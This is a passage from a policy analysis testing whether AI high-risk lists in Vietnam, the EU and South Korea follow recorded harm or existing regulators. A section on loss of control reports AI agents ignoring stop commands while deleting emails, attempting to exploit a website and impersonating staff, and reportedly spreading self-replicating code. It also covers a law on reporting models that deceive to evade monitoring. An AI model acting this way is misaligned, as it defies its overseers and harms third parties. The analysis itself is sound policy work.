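| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The share of conversations that went badly fell by almost half, while the number rose by about two thirds. A regulator would look at the share to judge whether products are getting safer and at the number to judge expected harm. Neither figure counts deaths, and a bad response doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Where a death has followed, lawsuits allege that the chatbot contributed, which is hard to prove. The estimate also depends heavily on one company's data. After allowing for errors in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell.

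*Discrimination in hiring and credit* hardly appears in the databases. Only five of Atherton's 148 entries concern jobs, pricing or profiling. One is an allegation that Eightfold secretly scored job applicants for employers. The MIT tracker lists 243 incidents of discrimination and toxic content, but that category includes abusive chatbot output, so it can't be used to estimate how often software rejects people unfairly.

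Researchers usually find this kind of bias by testing software rather than from complaints. One researcher ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs marketed as detecting emotions, and both assigned Black players more negative emotions than white players. A player who saw only the result for his own photograph could not have noticed a pattern across hundreds of photographs. Such tests can measure the chance of harm in each use but not how many employers or lenders use the software, which is also needed to calculate the expected harm.

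Harm from police use of face recognition is a little more visible, because people who are wrongly arrested know that something has gone wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union has counted more than a dozen such arrests. Even so, a June 2021 arrest in Maryland did not appear in the AI Incident Database until 2026.

### How harms drop out of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record has to exist and reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

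Suppose a program wrongly rejects an applicant for a warehouse job. She gets a rejection email and assumes that someone else had more experience. She may never learn that software read her CV, and if she does, she can't compare her result with other applicants'. A fatal robotaxi crash is easy to notice and report because there is a wreck, a police report and probably television coverage.

Losses compound across the six filters. If an event has a 90% chance of passing each one, about 53% of such events reach the database, but if the chance is 50%, fewer than 2% do. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how one harm can appear in the record more than 30 times as often as another that is equally common.

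According to Mengesha and colleagues, the events most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, with articulate English-speaking victims, in fashionable fields or regulated sectors. Slow, diffuse harms to poorer or more remote people in fields without a regulator are the least likely. Their example is a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

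Regulators produce much of the evidence of harm, which makes it harder to test whether a high-risk list follows harm. This evidence includes crash investigations, recall notices and registers of drug side effects. An official who tried to list the uses with the most documented harm would therefore tend to choose fields that are already regulated, and the list could look the same as one that followed regulators on purpose. The effect has limits, since fraud and fake images dominate the databases even though no particular ministry is responsible for them. Victims notice that their money is gone, and journalists like to cover deepfakes.

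Official reporting under the EU AI Act may make the problem worse. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report separately to the AI Office. Harm from an unlisted product built on a smaller model would usually fall outside both duties, so the reports will mostly cover uses already on the list. Mengesha and colleagues add that no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

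Companies do not fill the gap voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the risk warnings that the companies involved had given investors in filings with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. A company has much more reason to warn investors about a crash that could lead to a lawsuit than about damage spread thinly over millions of people who are unlikely to sue.

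### Harms with little or no record

Even a perfect record of past harm would be a poor guide to rare, very large losses. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year of an AI-aided attack that killed a million people. The expected harm would be 10,000 deaths a year, which would rank among the most serious harms on any list. Yet there would be about a 90% chance that ten years of records contained no such attack.

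Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%, and even that assumes the chance stayed constant. The systems of 2016 could not write working software from a description, so their safety record provides very little evidence about the risk from the agents of 2026.

*Cyberattack* is the best documented of these risks. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose by 89% in a year. Atherton's list includes an attacker that security researchers call JADEPUFFER, who reportedly used a language model to run a ransomware attack on a company's working database in July 2026. But when Mengesha and colleagues asked whether AI-aided cyberattacks were becoming more harmful relative to the number attempted, they again found the evidence too weak to classify. Defenders may never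 know that they stopped an attack, or whether AI helped to write it.

Companies' warnings to investors give some idea of what they expect. At the end of 2022, only one of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues tracked disclosed AI-related cyberattacks or weapons as a risk. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 6% of all new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year, and companies began to disclose many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. They may have been responding to a real change in the technology, or their lawyers may have been following other companies' filings. The warnings also concern losses to the company, which could be small even if an attack was disastrous for a hospital.

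Incident data are almost no help in judging the risk of *biological misuse*. RiskNet puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in one category, which makes up 18% of its incidents. That figure doesn't show how common AI-made weapons are, because the category would include both a stolen password and an engineered virus. None of the ten groups in Atherton's roundup concerns biological weapons. That could be because the danger is negligible, or because it is serious but the harm has not yet happened. To tell which, analysts have to rely on tests of what models can do and on experts' judgement of who might misuse them, and both are much more open to dispute than a crash report.

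*Loss of control*, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, has so far led mainly to near misses. In February 2026 an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite her commands to stop. In late October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The agents used publicly available frontier models, and Epoch had not approved the attempted exploit or been notified of it.

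A more alarming entry in the OECD's monitor, dated 27 September 2026, reports that OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models after agents exploited network vulnerabilities, accessed government data and released self-replicating code across the internet. A language model wrote that summary from news articles, so its details need checking against fuller accounts. If it is roughly right, a failure of control has already extended well beyond a single inbox.

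Near misses are the most direct evidence available about how control fails, though they can't give a probability of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The EU's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm, so an agent's failed attempt to break into a website would probably not qualify.

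California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, goes somewhat further. It requires developers to report a model that uses deception to evade their controls or monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when no one has been hurt. The rule excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. Developers normally have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law does not require the reports to be made public.

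## The lists set against harm and against regulators

The table below checks twelve kinds of harm against Vietnam's list, the EU's two annexes together, and South Korea's ten areas. The second column rates the evidence that AI itself causes the harm, not evidence that the field is dangerous. The ratings are rough judgements. In the third column, supervision counts as full only if a regulator routinely examined the systems, or the products that contain them, before the list existed.

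| Kind of harm | Evidence that AI causes it | Regulator beforehand | Vietnam | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Strong: crash filings and mileage | Yes | Listed | Listed, but the AI Act's duties don't apply directly | Listed |
| Medical devices | Moderate: makers report faults, but AI's part is often unclear | Yes | Surgical and treatment robots only | Listed | Listed |
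| Credit | Weak: few recorded cases | Yes | Large loans that no officer approves | Listed | Listed |
| Hiring | Weak: few recorded cases | No, only general law | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Schooling | Weak: few recorded cases | Partly: ministries supervise schools, not software | Three entries | Four entries | Assessment of pupils up to secondary school |
| Policing and borders | Moderate: known wrongful arrests | Partly: courts and data protection bodies | Little beyond face recognition at transport hubs | Nine entries | Police biometrics |
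| Fraud and impersonation | Strong that it is common, weak on total losses | Police, after the event | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Companion chatbots | Moderate: many bad conversations, disputed link to deaths | No | Not listed | Only if they read emotions from face or voice | Not listed |
| Recommendation feeds | Disputed | In the EU, for the largest platforms | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
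| Cyberattack | Moderate: reported attacks, AI's contribution unclear | For some targets, not for the tools | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Biological misuse | No recorded harm, only model tests and expert judgement | For laboratories, not for models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Mostly near misses | No | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

South Korea's law treats a system in a named area as high-risk only if it can also affect people significantly. When the law took effect, the government thought no system on the market qualified.

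The strength of the evidence of harm predicts very little about which uses are listed. The evidence is strongest for driving and fraud, yet all three lists cover driving and none covers fraud. The evidence on hiring is weak, but the EU and South Korea both list it. Whether a use was already supervised is a better predictor. Driving, medical devices and credit had full regulators, and all three lists include them at least in part. Among the uses with no specialised supervisor, only hiring is clearly on any of the lists.

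Twelve hand-picked rows can't prove much, and choosing different ones would weaken the pattern. Power grids, for example, have strong regulators, but Vietnam's list has no energy heading.

The lower half of the table is nearly empty partly because a list that classifies systems by intended purpose has trouble naming the harms there, even if its drafters want to. Fraud, cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control mostly happen when somebody uses a system against its maker's stated purpose, or when the system departs from that purpose.

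This excuse doesn't apply to companion chatbots and recommendation feeds, because their makers sell them for the use that worries people. The EU and South Korean drafters settled their lists before there was much evidence about chatbots and suicide. Vietnam's government signed its list in June 2026, after OpenAI had published its figures on suicidal users. The drafters may have thought that few Vietnamese use these products, or that the transparency tier was enough. But no ministry had companion chatbots as its field, and they don't fit under any of the six headings.

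### The over-representation ratio

A simple calculation shows how far a field's share of a list departs from its share of the harm:

over-representation ratio = share of entries ÷ share of harm

A ratio of 1 means a field has as many entries as its harm would justify, and a ratio of 2 means it has twice as many. Transport accounts for 31 of the 46 entries on Vietnam's list, or 67.4%, but nobody has measured its share of harm.

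One stand-in comes from Atherton's roundup, where at least nine of 148 incidents (6.1%) concerned robotaxis, giving a ratio of about 11. The 6.1% figure is worldwide, leaves out trains and aircraft, and ignores the severity of incidents. Researchers use incident collections heavily, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes, but largely to identify kinds of harm. One study it cites sorted 321 incidents into types of privacy risk, and another sorted 283 into types of system failure. Unlike those classifications, the ratio depends on the collection containing incidents in the right proportions.

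The other shares of harm in the next table, 20% and 50%, are pure assumptions. The columns show the list counted by entry, by entry with the 25 aviation entries merged into one, and by sector.

| Assumed share of harm | By entry (31 of 46) | With aviation merged (7 of 22) | By sector (1 of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1%, from incident reports | 11.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

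Whether transport is over-represented on the list depends on how the list is counted. Counted by entry, transport is over-represented in every row, and it would have to cause 67.4% of all AI harm to justify its share of the entries. Counted by sector, it is one heading of six and is under-represented in two of the three rows.

Neither count is very useful. The first depends on how finely airport work is divided up. The second gives the single judicial entry, on biometric identification in certain civil cases, the same weight as all driverless vehicles and all air traffic control. A better numerator would be the number of real products each entry covers. Providers must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of their high-risk systems, so the ministry should be able to count them after the main deadline in March 2027.

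The denominator is also a problem, because gap-filling concerns residual harm, the harm that remains after existing law applies. Suppose transport caused half of all AI harm before any law applied, existing safety rules removed nine tenths of that, and existing law removed a fifth of the harm everywhere else. Out of every 100 units of harm, 5 would remain in transport and 40 elsewhere. Transport's share of the remaining harm would be 11%, and the ratio by entry would rise from 1.3 to about 6. These figures are also assumed, but they show that a list can look nearly proportionate when measured against harm before any law applies and lopsided when measured against residual harm.

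Nobody appears to have published this ratio for an official high-risk list. The closest test is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, which draws on a project that has classified more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks and sectors they address. For harm, it used ratings from 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. It found that U.S. federal documents dealt with security, robustness and governance more often than with most socioeconomic, environmental and emerging risks.

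Expert ratings avoid the main weakness of incident counts because experts can consider harms that no newspaper has covered, though news coverage can also influence experts. The American study measures attention, whereas a high-risk list imposes duties, and a field could have dozens of documents about it but no binding rule. Still, researchers could rate Vietnam's six sectors, and the ones it left out, in the same way.

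### Vietnam

Comparing pairs of similar uses is more informative than the ratio, which depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose a family applies for two kinds of state support, one under an ethnic minority programme and one for a disabled child. Software rejects both applications, and no official looks at either. Vietnam's list covers the first use but not the second.

Under the list in VOV Giao thông's *Danh mục hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026), even software that only scores applications is high-risk if a state agency bases its decision on the score, but only when the decision is about which people or areas benefit from ethnic policy. The transport entry on licences is similarly limited to the Ministry of Construction's files.

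Harm and, as far as anyone can tell, protection under other laws are similar on either side of these limits. The main difference is which ministry is responsible. Ethnic minority applicants are arguably in more danger from bad software, because many are poor and some don't speak Vietnamese as a first language. That is a good reason to list systems that infer people's ethnicity or religion, but it doesn't justify how the list treats construction licences.

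These seven ethnic and religious entries don't fully fit the idea that the list follows the reach of existing regulators either. The Ministry of Ethnic and Religious Affairs runs programmes and has no tradition of certifying machines. Its own offices would probably be among the main users of the listed software, and four of the seven entries need an outside certificate for which the ministry had no existing procedure. So if the list follows ministries, it does so more loosely than the aviation entries suggest, covering what ministries administer as well as what they inspect.

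The fields dropped between the draft and the final list are hard to explain under any of the three accounts. The February draft named energy, telecommunications and insurance, according to MLex, and all three have supervisors. The Ministry of Industry and Trade handles energy, and the Ministry of Finance handles insurance. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which proposed the list, has been responsible for telecommunications since a merger in 2025. If having a regulator were enough to put a field on the list, telecommunications should have been the easiest to keep.

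Harm doesn't explain the omissions well, since a faulty program that controls a power grid could black out a city. Officials might instead have been filling gaps in existing law, and decided that it already dealt with energy and telecommunications. But by that reasoning they should have dropped aviation first, because few industries have stricter safety rules. Aviation kept 25 entries.

In Vietnam, a field seems to have needed its own public body to get on the list, and something else decided which of those fields stayed. Harm is a minimum condition. Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), the government newspaper's summary, gives two tests for an entry: the system can cause significant harm, and the decree doesn't exempt it. Thousands of systems would pass both. Of the three accounts, reach-tracking comes closest, though the figure of 31 doesn't prove it.

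### The European Union

Annex I lists laws that existing regulators enforce, so its coverage follows those regulators' reach. But the duties attached to the list are meant to fill gaps in those laws, though most of them do not apply to cars and aircraft.

Annex III is different, most clearly in its employment entries. No European agency approved CV-sorting software before employers used it, so a list based on existing regulators would have omitted hiring. A list based on recorded harm would probably have omitted it too, since rejected applicants hardly appear in the databases. Hiring belongs on a list that fills gaps, because discrimination law depends on complaints from applicants, who seldom know that software read their CVs.

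Hiring could also be on the list because its expected harm is large. Nearly everyone applies for a job at some point, so even a small error rate affects many people. Recommendation feeds help to separate the two explanations because they reach even more people, yet the negotiators left them off. That would be strange if they had ranked uses by expected harm, but it fits gap-filling, because the Digital Services Act already covered the largest platforms. That law is in active use. Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released second report* records that on 1 July 2026 the two bodies published their second annual review of the platforms' systemic risks and of measures to reduce them.

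Existing supervision left a gap in credit scoring, though a narrower one than in hiring. Banks are among the most closely supervised firms in Europe, but a bank supervisor's first concern is whether borrowers will repay. A program can predict repayment accurately and still treat some groups unfairly.

Annex III therefore mostly fills gaps in other law, but only for decisions that institutions make about people, such as whether to employ, admit, insure or arrest them. It doesn't cover harms from products people use at home, even when other law does little about them.

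The Commission's yearly review of the annex is supposed to catch such omissions. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for the first review. The Commission adopted its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. A month later the Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus, which left all 25 entries in the annex unchanged.

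### South Korea

South Korea's list is somewhere between the other two. It includes energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport, which all had a law and an authority already. Drafters who only wanted to fill gaps in regulation would have had little reason to include nuclear power stations. But South Korea's drafters also added hiring, which had no comparable supervisor, to the same area as lending.

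The areas named in the Korean list follow the reach of existing regulators. Because the decree accepts compliance with similar laws, the list's duties should add requirements mainly where those regulators are weak. In practice the duties have had almost no effect, and since the list covers almost no harm for now, it would be odd to say that it tracks harm.

### Objections

One reply is that regulators exist because of earlier harm. Governments created aviation authorities after crashes and medicines agencies after poisonings, so a list that matches regulators may indirectly match harm.

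This is right about which fields to look at first, and it is the main reason not to treat Vietnam's transport heading as suspicious in itself. It explains much less about the entries under that heading. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* gives software that allocates airport slots and aircraft gates as an example of what the list contains, and it is hard to think of a disaster that would have led anyone to regulate gate allocation for safety. A regulator's existence is also evidence of where people were dying when the government set it up, which is a better guide to where a faulty machine can kill than to the harm from cloned voices, which hardly anybody could make ten years ago.

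If the objection is right and concern about harm produced both the regulators and the lists, drafters should still have included some dangerous uses that no regulator covers. The EU included hiring, but Vietnam's list has no clear example.

A second objection is that lists protect rights as well as lives. If harm were counted in deaths or lost money, Vietnam's seven ethnic and religious entries would have a harm share near zero, and dividing by it would give an absurdly high ratio. That would be a fault in the measure, because being sorted by religion for administrative purposes is a serious wrong even if nobody is injured.

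Such wrongs can be counted, at least roughly. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, lists breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights alongside deaths, property damage and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The ratio could likewise include wrongful refusals of benefits, with a severity assigned to them. People would disagree about that severity, as they do about how many lost jobs equal a death.

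Some people think rights shouldn't go into a sum at all, because everyone has them regardless of how many others are affected. That view is respectable, and it would make the ratio irrelevant to much of Annex III. It also implies that if a person has a right to have an official review a refusal, that right can't depend on which office refused. Annex III meets this standard for public benefits, because one entry covers eligibility for essential benefits and services generally. Vietnam's list doesn't, because it protects the family in the earlier example for one application but not the other.

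Finally, a use that is off the list may still fall under a ban, a transparency duty or some other law. Vietnam's middle tier, for instance, requires labels. Its providers must also classify their systems, notify the science ministry and explain a system's purpose, main input data and risk controls on request, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's Multi-Layered AI Development Framework*.

How good this answer is depends on the harm. A transparency notice tells the user of a companion chatbot that she is talking to a machine, which she already knew, and does nothing about what the chatbot says when she mentions suicide. Fraud is illegal everywhere, but a criminal who clones a voice won't label it as AI-generated, and the police usually get involved after the money is gone.

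Officials can also be wrong about what other rules cover, or slow to act when they find a gap. Bertuzzi reported that in March 2026 the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The new ban applied from December, after the images had been circulating for years.

The argument that other law already covers a use also has to apply to the uses on a list. If the Digital Services Act is a good reason to leave out recommendation feeds, then the certification of aircraft and air traffic systems is at least as good a reason to leave out much of Vietnam's aviation section.

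## Why drafters follow existing regulators, and when they are right to

Most of the officials who write high-risk lists work for a ministry that covers a particular field. A list can therefore favor fields that already have regulators, even if nobody decided that aircraft matter more than hiring software.

### What ministries know and want to keep

Suppose a science ministry gives every other ministry a month to suggest AI systems for its high-risk list. The officials who handle airports can answer easily because they know what a runway-debris detector does, which regulation mentions it, and what happens when it misses a bolt. No ministry is responsible for companion chatbots, so none suggests them.

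This is only a guess about the origin of Vietnam's list, since the ministries' comments on the drafts haven't been found. American environmental policy offers better evidence of the same habit. Morgenstern, then head of policy analysis at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described it in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). An established programme has employees who want it to continue and outside groups who support it. It also has years of monitoring data, engineering studies and toxicology, which can justify spending more on it. Anyone proposing a programme for a new problem has little data and struggles to make the case.

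Morgenstern added that the agency rarely compared one programme with another. Its priorities were mostly the sum of decisions each programme had made for itself. If Vietnam's ministries worked this way, that would explain why gate allocation at airports has an entry while software that reads X-rays has none. Anyone comparing all 46 entries would probably have noticed the discrepancy, but a ministry checking only its own heading would not.

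Ministries also have their own authority to protect, and Vietnam's decision requires AI to leave officials' powers intact, according to Báo Chính phủ. Software that approves religious registrations without an official puts applicants at risk and takes power from the office that normally approves them. That may be why the list has seven entries for ethnic and religious affairs, although the ministry responsible never certified machines. Concern for applicants would have led to much the same wording, so the text can't show which motive mattered more.

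A regulator that can write its own rules has less need for a national list. The State Bank of Vietnam may have been content with two entries because it has its own proposed risk levels.

### Tests and legal powers

A conformity assessment needs an assessor and a standard to assess against. An airport can test a debris detector by scattering bolts on a closed runway and counting how many it finds. It is much less clear how anyone would test whether a program's alerts will distress a child, although Vietnam's list includes that condition.

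The EU listed its high-risk uses before the necessary standards were ready. According to the European Parliament's announcement of the provisional deal, legislators then postponed the high-risk duties so that those standards and support measures would be in place. A drafter elsewhere could reasonably prefer fields that already have standards. Vietnam's drafters didn't always choose such fields, since most of their entries that need an outside certifier are in ethnic and religious affairs.

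Legal powers restrict officials even within a single agency. In 1991 the EPA worked under about a dozen environmental statutes, each with its own approach and standards. According to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, this left the agency little room to set priorities by risk. The EPA had organised its offices to match the statutes, and its outside scientific advisers observed in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) that each office concentrated on the problems it had a mandate to fix and that staff generally didn't ask which problems were more serious.

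Vietnam's law similarly divides the work, with ministries writing detailed AI requirements for the sectors they manage. The Ministry of Construction has no power over pharmacy licences, which would explain why the transport entry on licensing software covers only that ministry's own files. But this narrow wording was not necessary, because the Prime Minister signs the list for the whole government and could have approved one entry on automatic refusals by any public office.

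### What industries ask for

The EU's negotiations over the Digital Omnibus left the clearest record of lobbying. Talks collapsed on 28 April 2026. According to techUK, a British technology trade body, they collapsed because negotiators disagreed over whether products with their own safety laws should stay directly under the AI Act or be regulated mainly under those laws. Negotiators reached a deal nine days later, and machinery was the main product it placed primarily under its own safety law.

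Germany, which has a very large machinery industry, had pressed hard to limit the Act's reach over industry, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety standards body KAN, describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment and estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The estimate comes from an interested party, but it gives some idea of why manufacturers cared.

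Medical device makers wanted much the same thing and didn't get it. *AI Act deal lands* (MedTech Europe, 2026) says their association had asked for a single route to compliance through the existing medical device rules, and attributes the different result for industrial AI to German pressure. In June, MedTech Europe (2026) repeated that it had wanted this "from the very beginning". According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission had proposed a fix for medical devices in December. A familiar supervisor and the Commission's support were therefore not enough. Device makers may still get some relief when the Commission decides which of the AI Act's duties existing product laws already cover.

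This lobbying pushes the opposite way from the ministries' habits. A company that already answers to one regulator doesn't want to answer to another for the same product, so it asks for the new duties to apply elsewhere. When it succeeds, the AI law's direct duties move away from supervised fields. The pressure depends on an industry's influence rather than on how well the old rules work, though it may look like an effort to fill regulatory gaps.

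Most of the available submissions in Vietnam come from people concerned with software in general. Lexcomm (2025), a law firm commenting on a draft of the AI law for a chamber of commerce workshop, warned of the burden on providers with thousands of models or systems worldwide. It suggested limiting classification and assessment duties to systems on the Prime Minister's list or likely to be added to it. The government later made the list closed, which gave providers much of the certainty this limit would have offered, though there is no evidence that the firm's comment caused the change.

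The software industry group BSA (2026) filed comments on 12 February, eight days after the ministry released its draft list, and objected to the "extremely short consultation period". Its main recommendations concerned incident reports, the requirement for a legal contact in Vietnam, and labels on AI-generated content. In May, BSA joined the US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups in a letter to the government (BSA published a Vietnamese version). They asked for full public consultation on the list and for phased deadlines for new systems, like those for existing ones. The final decision gave systems launched in the first six months until March 2027 to comply.

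None of these requests was to add or remove a particular field. A company that sells the same software to banks, schools and airports has more reason to care about deadlines and paperwork than about the number of aviation entries. A short consultation also favours officials who already have technical definitions. A charity for disabled people would have needed longer to work out that the list protected applicants under ethnic policy but not the families it helps.

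### "Unfinished Business"

The EPA once ranked its whole field by risk, something no drafter of a high-risk list appears to have done. Over about nine months in 1986 and 1987, roughly 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems, including abandoned waste sites, pesticide residues on food, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The agency published the result in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

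Four groups each ranked the problems by one kind of risk: cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, or "welfare" effects such as haze and damage to materials. Nobody tried to combine the four rankings or decide which kind of risk mattered most. The groups considered only the risk that remained with existing controls in place. They deliberately ignored the cost and difficulty of reducing each risk, and whether the EPA had legal power to act on it. Morgenstern says that leaving out controllability made the work more manageable and less threatening to participants, because a low rank didn't translate directly into a smaller budget.

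The experts had to rely on judgement much more than they had expected. For hazardous air pollutants, they had reasonably good data on only about 30 chemicals out of hundreds or possibly thousands, and had to guess whether those 30 posed most of the danger or a small part of it. Anyone who ranks AI uses from incident databases has the same difficulty.

The results didn't match the agency's priorities very well. Radon, other indoor air pollution, global warming and workers' exposure to chemicals were relatively high risks that got little effort. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks got a lot of effort but ranked medium or low. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion, since polls showed that people worried most about chemical waste and much less about indoor air.

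Some of the problems the EPA neglected were at the limits of its legal authority. It had no clear authority over indoor air, and another agency was mainly responsible for consumer products. But the EPA also gave little effort to pesticide risks, which it did regulate. This precedent supports the view that legal mandates shape priorities, though Congress often wrote those mandates in response to public alarm.

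Morgenstern didn't conclude that the priorities were wrong. Industrial water pollution seemed a small risk partly because the agency had worked so hard to control it, and it might have become a large one again if the agency had stopped. The risk from waste sites, by contrast, seemed low even without much past effort. Every supervised field on an AI list raises the same question of whether its risk is low because of past regulation. Aviation probably resembles water pollution, so its low remaining harm would be a reason to keep the aviation regulator, though not necessarily to add AI duties.

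In 1989 the EPA's new administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the work. A committee of 39 outside experts reported in September 1990. Its first recommendation was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which goes further than targeting the greatest risks. Reilly used the report to open a national debate, and an issue of EPA Journal (1991) discussed whether Congress and the agency should rely more on comparisons of risk. GAO then urged the agency to work with Congress to move money from smaller risks to larger ones, while considering cost and feasibility.

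However, Congress had already committed much of the money. The EPA projected at the time that annual costs connected with Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, would rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion in 2000. The 1987 ranking had put those sites at medium or low risk.

The method spread more easily among the states. Minard, who directed a centre for comparative risk at Vermont Law School, described projects in Vermont, Louisiana and Washington. The EPA spent about $1 million a year during the 1990s supporting such projects. It later told Congress that these comparisons had influenced research priorities and some regulatory programmes, but would most likely never set its priorities mechanically, because statutory deadlines, fairness and community concerns also counted. According to LSU Law, people who wanted cost-benefit analysis of every environmental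 protection also used the ranking as a political weapon.

### When following regulators does more good

The committee's wording points to the best argument for drafters who follow regulators. Putting a dangerous use on a list does nothing by itself. It helps only if somebody can make providers behave differently. Roughly:

benefit of listing = expected harm × (1 − share already prevented) × share of the rest that enforcement would remove − cost

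Here expected harm means the harm there would be with no law at all. The first two terms together give the residual harm. Consider two invented fields, before costs:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share already prevented | 80% | 0% |
| Residual harm | 200 | 400 |
| Share of the rest that enforcement would remove | 50% | 10% |
| Harm that listing prevents | 100 | 40 |

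Field A might be automated vehicles, where engineers can inspect the vehicles and order a recall. Field B might be companion chatbots, where there are no inspectors and no agreed test. Residual harm is twice as large in B, so a drafter who only filled gaps would list B first. But listing A prevents two and a half times as much harm, because enforcement works better there.

This justifies listing A first if the government can manage only one, but it doesn't otherwise justify leaving B off. Listing both prevents 140 units of harm, and B is worth adding if it costs less than 40. Drafters could defend leaving B off by showing that it would cost more than that, or that the same few officials would have to supervise both fields and would do worse in A as a result.

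The order is also fairly easy to reverse. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Listing A prevents | Listing B prevents | B overtakes A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable regulator for B raises its removable share from 10% to 40% | 100 | 160 | that share passes 25% |
| Existing law prevents 95% of the harm in A | 25 | 40 | that share passes 92% |
| A's regulator would fix most of the rest anyway, so listing removes only 15% | 30 | 40 | listing removes less than 20% |
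| Expected harm in B grows to 1,200 | 100 | 120 | harm passes 1,000 |

Building the regulator for B would prevent an extra 120 units of harm a year, more than listing A does. It would be worth doing if it cost less than the harm it prevented, but recruiting staff and developing tests takes time. Delays in setting up national authorities were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

Growth could reverse the order without any government decision. The estimated number of chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm that went badly in the United States rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025. If harm in B grew at that rate, it would pass 1,000 in less than two years. So a drafter who follows regulators because they are ready now needs to look at B again soon.

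The third row matters most for a strong regulator. A competent aviation authority may enforce the AI duties well, but it might also have dealt with the AI under its own law, in which case the list didn't cause the improvement. In Vietnam, providers may assess their own systems under every transport entry, so the AI law seems unlikely to remove half of the harm that aviation certification had missed. Driverless cars are a better candidate for Field A, because rules written for human drivers probably prevent less of the harm.

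Morgenstern would have questioned the 10% in Field B. He suspected that the first actions in a neglected area achieve the most and that each later one achieves less, though he admitted that his office hadn't done the analysis to support this. The first steps he had in mind were research, public education and new legislation, most of which can begin without a list. Radon had no manufacturer to regulate, so the useful first step was to get people to test their houses. Companion chatbots do have manufacturers, but a requirement to publish data on conversations about suicide might do more at first than a conformity assessment against a standard nobody has written.

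Listing can also help create the missing capacity. A provider on Vietnam's list has to notify the science ministry and keep logs, so officials get records they wouldn't otherwise have. Without such records, a new field stays in the position Morgenstern described, where a lack of data makes it hard to argue for the staff who would collect it. The EU listed hiring before any authority routinely inspected hiring software. Once the duties start in December 2027, the first inspections should give some idea of whether the removable share is nearer 10% or 40%.

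## How general-purpose models fall outside sectoral lists

Inspectors can start to learn about a use once it is on a list, but general-purpose models are rarely listed, because lists name uses and a model that can do most office tasks has no particular one. The same assistant can plan a holiday for one customer, rank job applicants for another, pay a third's invoices and look for weaknesses in a hospital's software. Whether any of these uses triggers high-risk duties, and for whom, depends on how the law treats the model, its stated purpose and a customer who changes that purpose.

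### From the model to its use

A *model* is the file of numbers that training produces. A *system* is something a person can use, such as a chatbot with a text box, standing instructions and a search tool. Recital 97 in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble describes a model as a component that needs further parts to become a system. The Act's high-risk duties apply only to systems.

Vietnam's decree is more explicit. Article 6, which Nam Dương reproduces, covers a model only as a component of a specific system. A laboratory that rents its model to software firms would probably have nothing to classify in Vietnam, but each firm would have to classify the product it built.

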